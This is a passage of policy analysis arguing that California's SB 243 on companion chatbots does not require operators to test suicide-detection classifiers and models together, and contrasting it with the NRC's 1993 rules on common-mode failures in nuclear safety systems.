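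California Legislature's *CA SB243* doesn't require anyone to test the layers together. It requires operators to report annually on their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, and to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This requirement covers measuring what users express, but not how often every safeguard misses it. An operator could comply with a well-validated classifier and a written protocol without ever running the classifier and the model on the same conversations. The report may include only the items the law lists, so a company that calculated a joint miss rate would have to publish it elsewhere.

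An earlier version of the bill required regular third-party audits, with a summary of the findings on the operator's website, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An outside auditor might have asked to see the layers tested together, though the committee's description doesn't mention such a test. Amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature.

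The nuclear rules are much more specific. Since 1993 the NRC's policy has called for applicants to analyse each postulated common-mode failure against each event in the plant's accident analysis. If a failure could disable a safety function, the 1993 policy required a different means of performing that function, with documented reasons why the same failure was unlikely to disable that means too. The California Legislature's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* has no counterpart to these rules. It does let injured people sue over violations, so a court could end up examining how an operator's safeguards worked together after they had failed to protect someone.
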